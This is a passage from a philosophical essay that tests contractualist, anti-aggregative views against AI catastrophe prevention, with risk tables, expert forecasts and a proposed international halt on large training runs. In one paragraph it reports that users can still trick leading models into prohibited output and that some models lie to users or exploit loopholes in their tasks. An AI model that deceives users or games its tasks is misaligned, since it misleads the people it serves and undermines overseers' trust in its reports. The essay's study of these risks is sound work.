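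If Ord is right, even perfect protection from the rare asteroids that could end human life would give each person one unit and have a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. A government that funds such protection but refuses the AI measure can't justify the refusal by appealing to individual prospects or the likelihood of success.

### The tests side by side

The table below applies every proposed test to the four policies and to AI catastrophe prevention, with the two targets in separate rows.

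| | Improves each person's prospects | Nearly certain to save someone | Part of a programme nearly certain to save someone | Works if the danger comes | Guards against an imposed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Yes, by between 1 in 150 and 1 in 175,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since people infect one another |
| Automatic braking | Yes, by 1 in 12,000 | Yes | Yes | Often, and each near-collision is a new chance | Partly |
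| Asteroid detection | By less than 1 in a million | No | Only over tens of thousands of years, or grouped with other hazards | Probably, if deflection or evacuation follows | No |
| Nuclear regulation | For neighbours, by 1 in 1.7 million per millirem | Yes for routine releases, no for accidents | For accidents, only if grouped with other hazards | Yes, if engineers have tested the equipment | Yes |
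| AI, people now alive | By 1 in 10,000 on the assumption above | No | Only if grouped with other hazards | Unknown | Yes |
| AI, far-future people | Very slightly | No | Only if grouped with other hazards | Very doubtful | Yes |

Whether an AI measure improves people's prospects depends on both the risk it removes and the losses it imposes. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it costs each person a little money, but slowing AI down could impose much larger losses on some people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect AI to bring large gains in health and income, though they doubt that it will make people more satisfied with their lives. Suppose a woman has a fatal illness, and a pause in AI development would take away a one-in-100 chance of a cure arriving in time.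 She would lose 10,000 units from the pause and gain 100 from the added safety. Pairwise comparison would then forbid the pause for her sake, though it might still require the research.

An AI catastrophe could also do worse than kill people, which would strengthen their claims. In the Rethink Priorities post, Fischer and his co-author accept that halving one person's 0.02 per cent risk of fifty years of torture could matter more than halving another's 20 per cent risk of death. But they doubt that this adds much to the case for AI work, because such an outcome requires a very specific kind of failure, and they think contractualists may ignore low enough probabilities.

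No AI measure is nearly certain to save someone from a global catastrophe, because its chance of doing so can't exceed the chance of the catastrophe. Even if that chance were 10 per cent by 2100, the highest figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's table, a perfect remedy would have a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. A strict ex post contractualist would have to leave everyone on earth exposed to the 10 per cent risk in order to save one dying patient. This is much harder to believe than the verdict on Arthur's donation, though the two choices have the same structure. A partial aggregationist who counts only claims at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim would only just accept the perfect remedy, and would reject one that halved the risk.

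Grouping AI measures with others in a programme doesn't help much if they all address global catastrophes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progress is rapid. On that estimate, a government that prevented every such catastrophe would still probably have saved no one. If it instead grouped AI measures with flood protection and road safety, the programme as a whole would be certain to save lives. But the inaudible siren would also pass the test if it were grouped this way, so the grouping doesn't support the AI measure or the volcano project.

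A programme aimed at AI accidents of every size would do better. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. If the chance of an event that would kill 50 people were 62 per cent, and safety rules halved it, each victim would have a claim of 310,000 units. A partial aggregationist would find that these claims together outweigh the claims of 15 dying patients. The 62 per cent includes events that only destroy property, so each claim would really be smaller. Rules that keep power stations running may also do nothing to prevent the loss of control that worries longtermists.

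Curran's reliability defence suits dangers that recur, as earthquakes do. A catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so considering a longer period helps only to the extent that it raises the chance that the catastrophe would have happened by then. In the rapid scenario, the forecasts rise from 1 per cent for 2030 to 10 per cent for 2100. But the test also depends on whether the remedy works, which is the hardest question about AI.

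AI passes the test of imposed risk more clearly than any of the policies except nuclear regulation. Regulators applying their usual limits would find the danger excessive. A 0.1 per cent risk of death by 2050 is about one in 24,000 a year, roughly 80 times the limit that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets for sudden deaths near a reactor. A 5 per cent risk is about one in 480 a year, about 20 times the level that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers intolerable for members of the public. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10 per cent chance of extinction that many experts give. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but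 the comparison also holds with lower estimates.

AI developers can reply, as reactor operators cannot, that someone else would impose the same risk if they stopped. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to build superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. If the strength of a claim depends only on the difference that one choice makes, a citizen has a weak claim against any single developer whose rivals would soon take its place. Two factories that poison a river could each make the same excuse if either would have poisoned it alone. The excuse fails against a rule that binds all developers at once, so a claim against imposed risk supports regulation and international agreements better than it supports asking one company to stop.

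### Whether AI safety measures work

A defender of the anti-aggregative view can grant all of this and still object that nobody knows whether AI safety measures work. The assumption of one in 10,000 might be far too high. Brakes stop cars on a test track, and vaccines have prevented deaths in trials, but no comparable trial exists for measures to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

By late 2026, there is some evidence that safety concerns change what developers and governments do. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. It also reports that experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

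None of this shows that a catastrophe has become less likely. Withholding a model lowers the risk only if releasing it would have increased the danger and no rival releases a similar model a few months later. A pause in training would help only if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On that estimate, an American pause would postpone the danger by about half a year unless other countries joined.

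Waiting for a record of success won't settle the question either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and good regulation would halve it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is then about 90 per cent without the regulation and 95 per cent with it, so ten safe years would be only weak evidence that the regulation worked. The evidence has to come from smaller failures, and so far much of it is discouraging. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into producing output their developers try to prevent, and that some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to stop them.

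This evidence counts against particular remedies, some more than others. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, may fail because the problem is too hard. A halt would work more simply, by keeping dangerous systems from being built. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above a set amount of computation, monitor smaller training runs, and track the specialised chips that training depends on. They think this would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist and that technical advances could weaken it. These doubts are about enforcement, so a contractualist who rejects alignment research as unproven would still need a separate reason to reject a treaty.

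The closest thing to an estimate of a policy's effect is the difference between the experts' two scenarios. Their forecast risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 4 percentage points lower with slow AI progress than with rapid progress. If the speed of progress caused the whole difference, a policy that moved the world from the rapid scenario to the slow one would lower an average person's risk of death by between one in 250 and one in 25. The upper end is a larger reduction than the diphtheria vaccine provides. But the forecasters were describing two possible worlds, not the results of a policy, and a world with slow progress may be safer for reasons that no government controls. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, acting early would lower the risk by less than 4 points.

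### What ignorance permits

A contractualist could still say that an untested measure gives nobody much of a claim. Her best argument is that we may not know whether the measure makes people safer or less safe. If careful developers pause, careless ones may take the lead. Research that makes a model obedient also makes it more useful, which could bring more dangerous models sooner. Plausible remedies can do harm in medicine too. The cholesterol drug clofibrate, for example, seems to have killed more people than it saved. When we don't know whether a measure helps or harms, multiplying a 5 per cent risk by a guessed improvement gives a number that nobody has reason to accept. Letting someone create claims merely by naming a terrible danger and an untested remedy would allow a version of Pascal's Mugging.

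The critic can answer that uncertainty weakens a claim but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose we think a measure has a one-in-ten chance of removing a tenth of a 5 per cent risk, and would otherwise do nothing. Each person's risk falls by one in 2,000, the same reduction each resident gets from the engineering project in Natural Disaster. These numbers are invented, but a contractualist who says the true benefit is negligible is also relying on an estimate. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who manage risks often have to extract probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. The managers went ahead with the launch despite warnings about the cold from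 the engineers who made the booster rockets.

Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before we take it seriously. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger from AI, and suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. An anti-aggregationist won't accept the part of his argument that contrasts the seven people who died on the *Challenger* with the eight billion whom AI might kill, because she doesn't think that eight billion small claims add up. But another part doesn't depend on the total. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because for each patient a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary test, and every citizen can make the same argument about AI on her own behalf.

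That point holds only when a mistaken precaution does little harm. It justifies making a developer delay a product or pay for tests, since the worst result of a false alarm is lost money or time. It doesn't justify Arthur's donation, because acting on a false alarm would leave ten patients dead. The contractualist can therefore still object to his donation, but she must also object to taking money from dying patients for an untested vaccine. She would ordinarily want a trial of the vaccine before deciding. The nearest equivalent for AI is studies of whether safety measures work, and a government can require developers to pay for them without taking anything from the patients.
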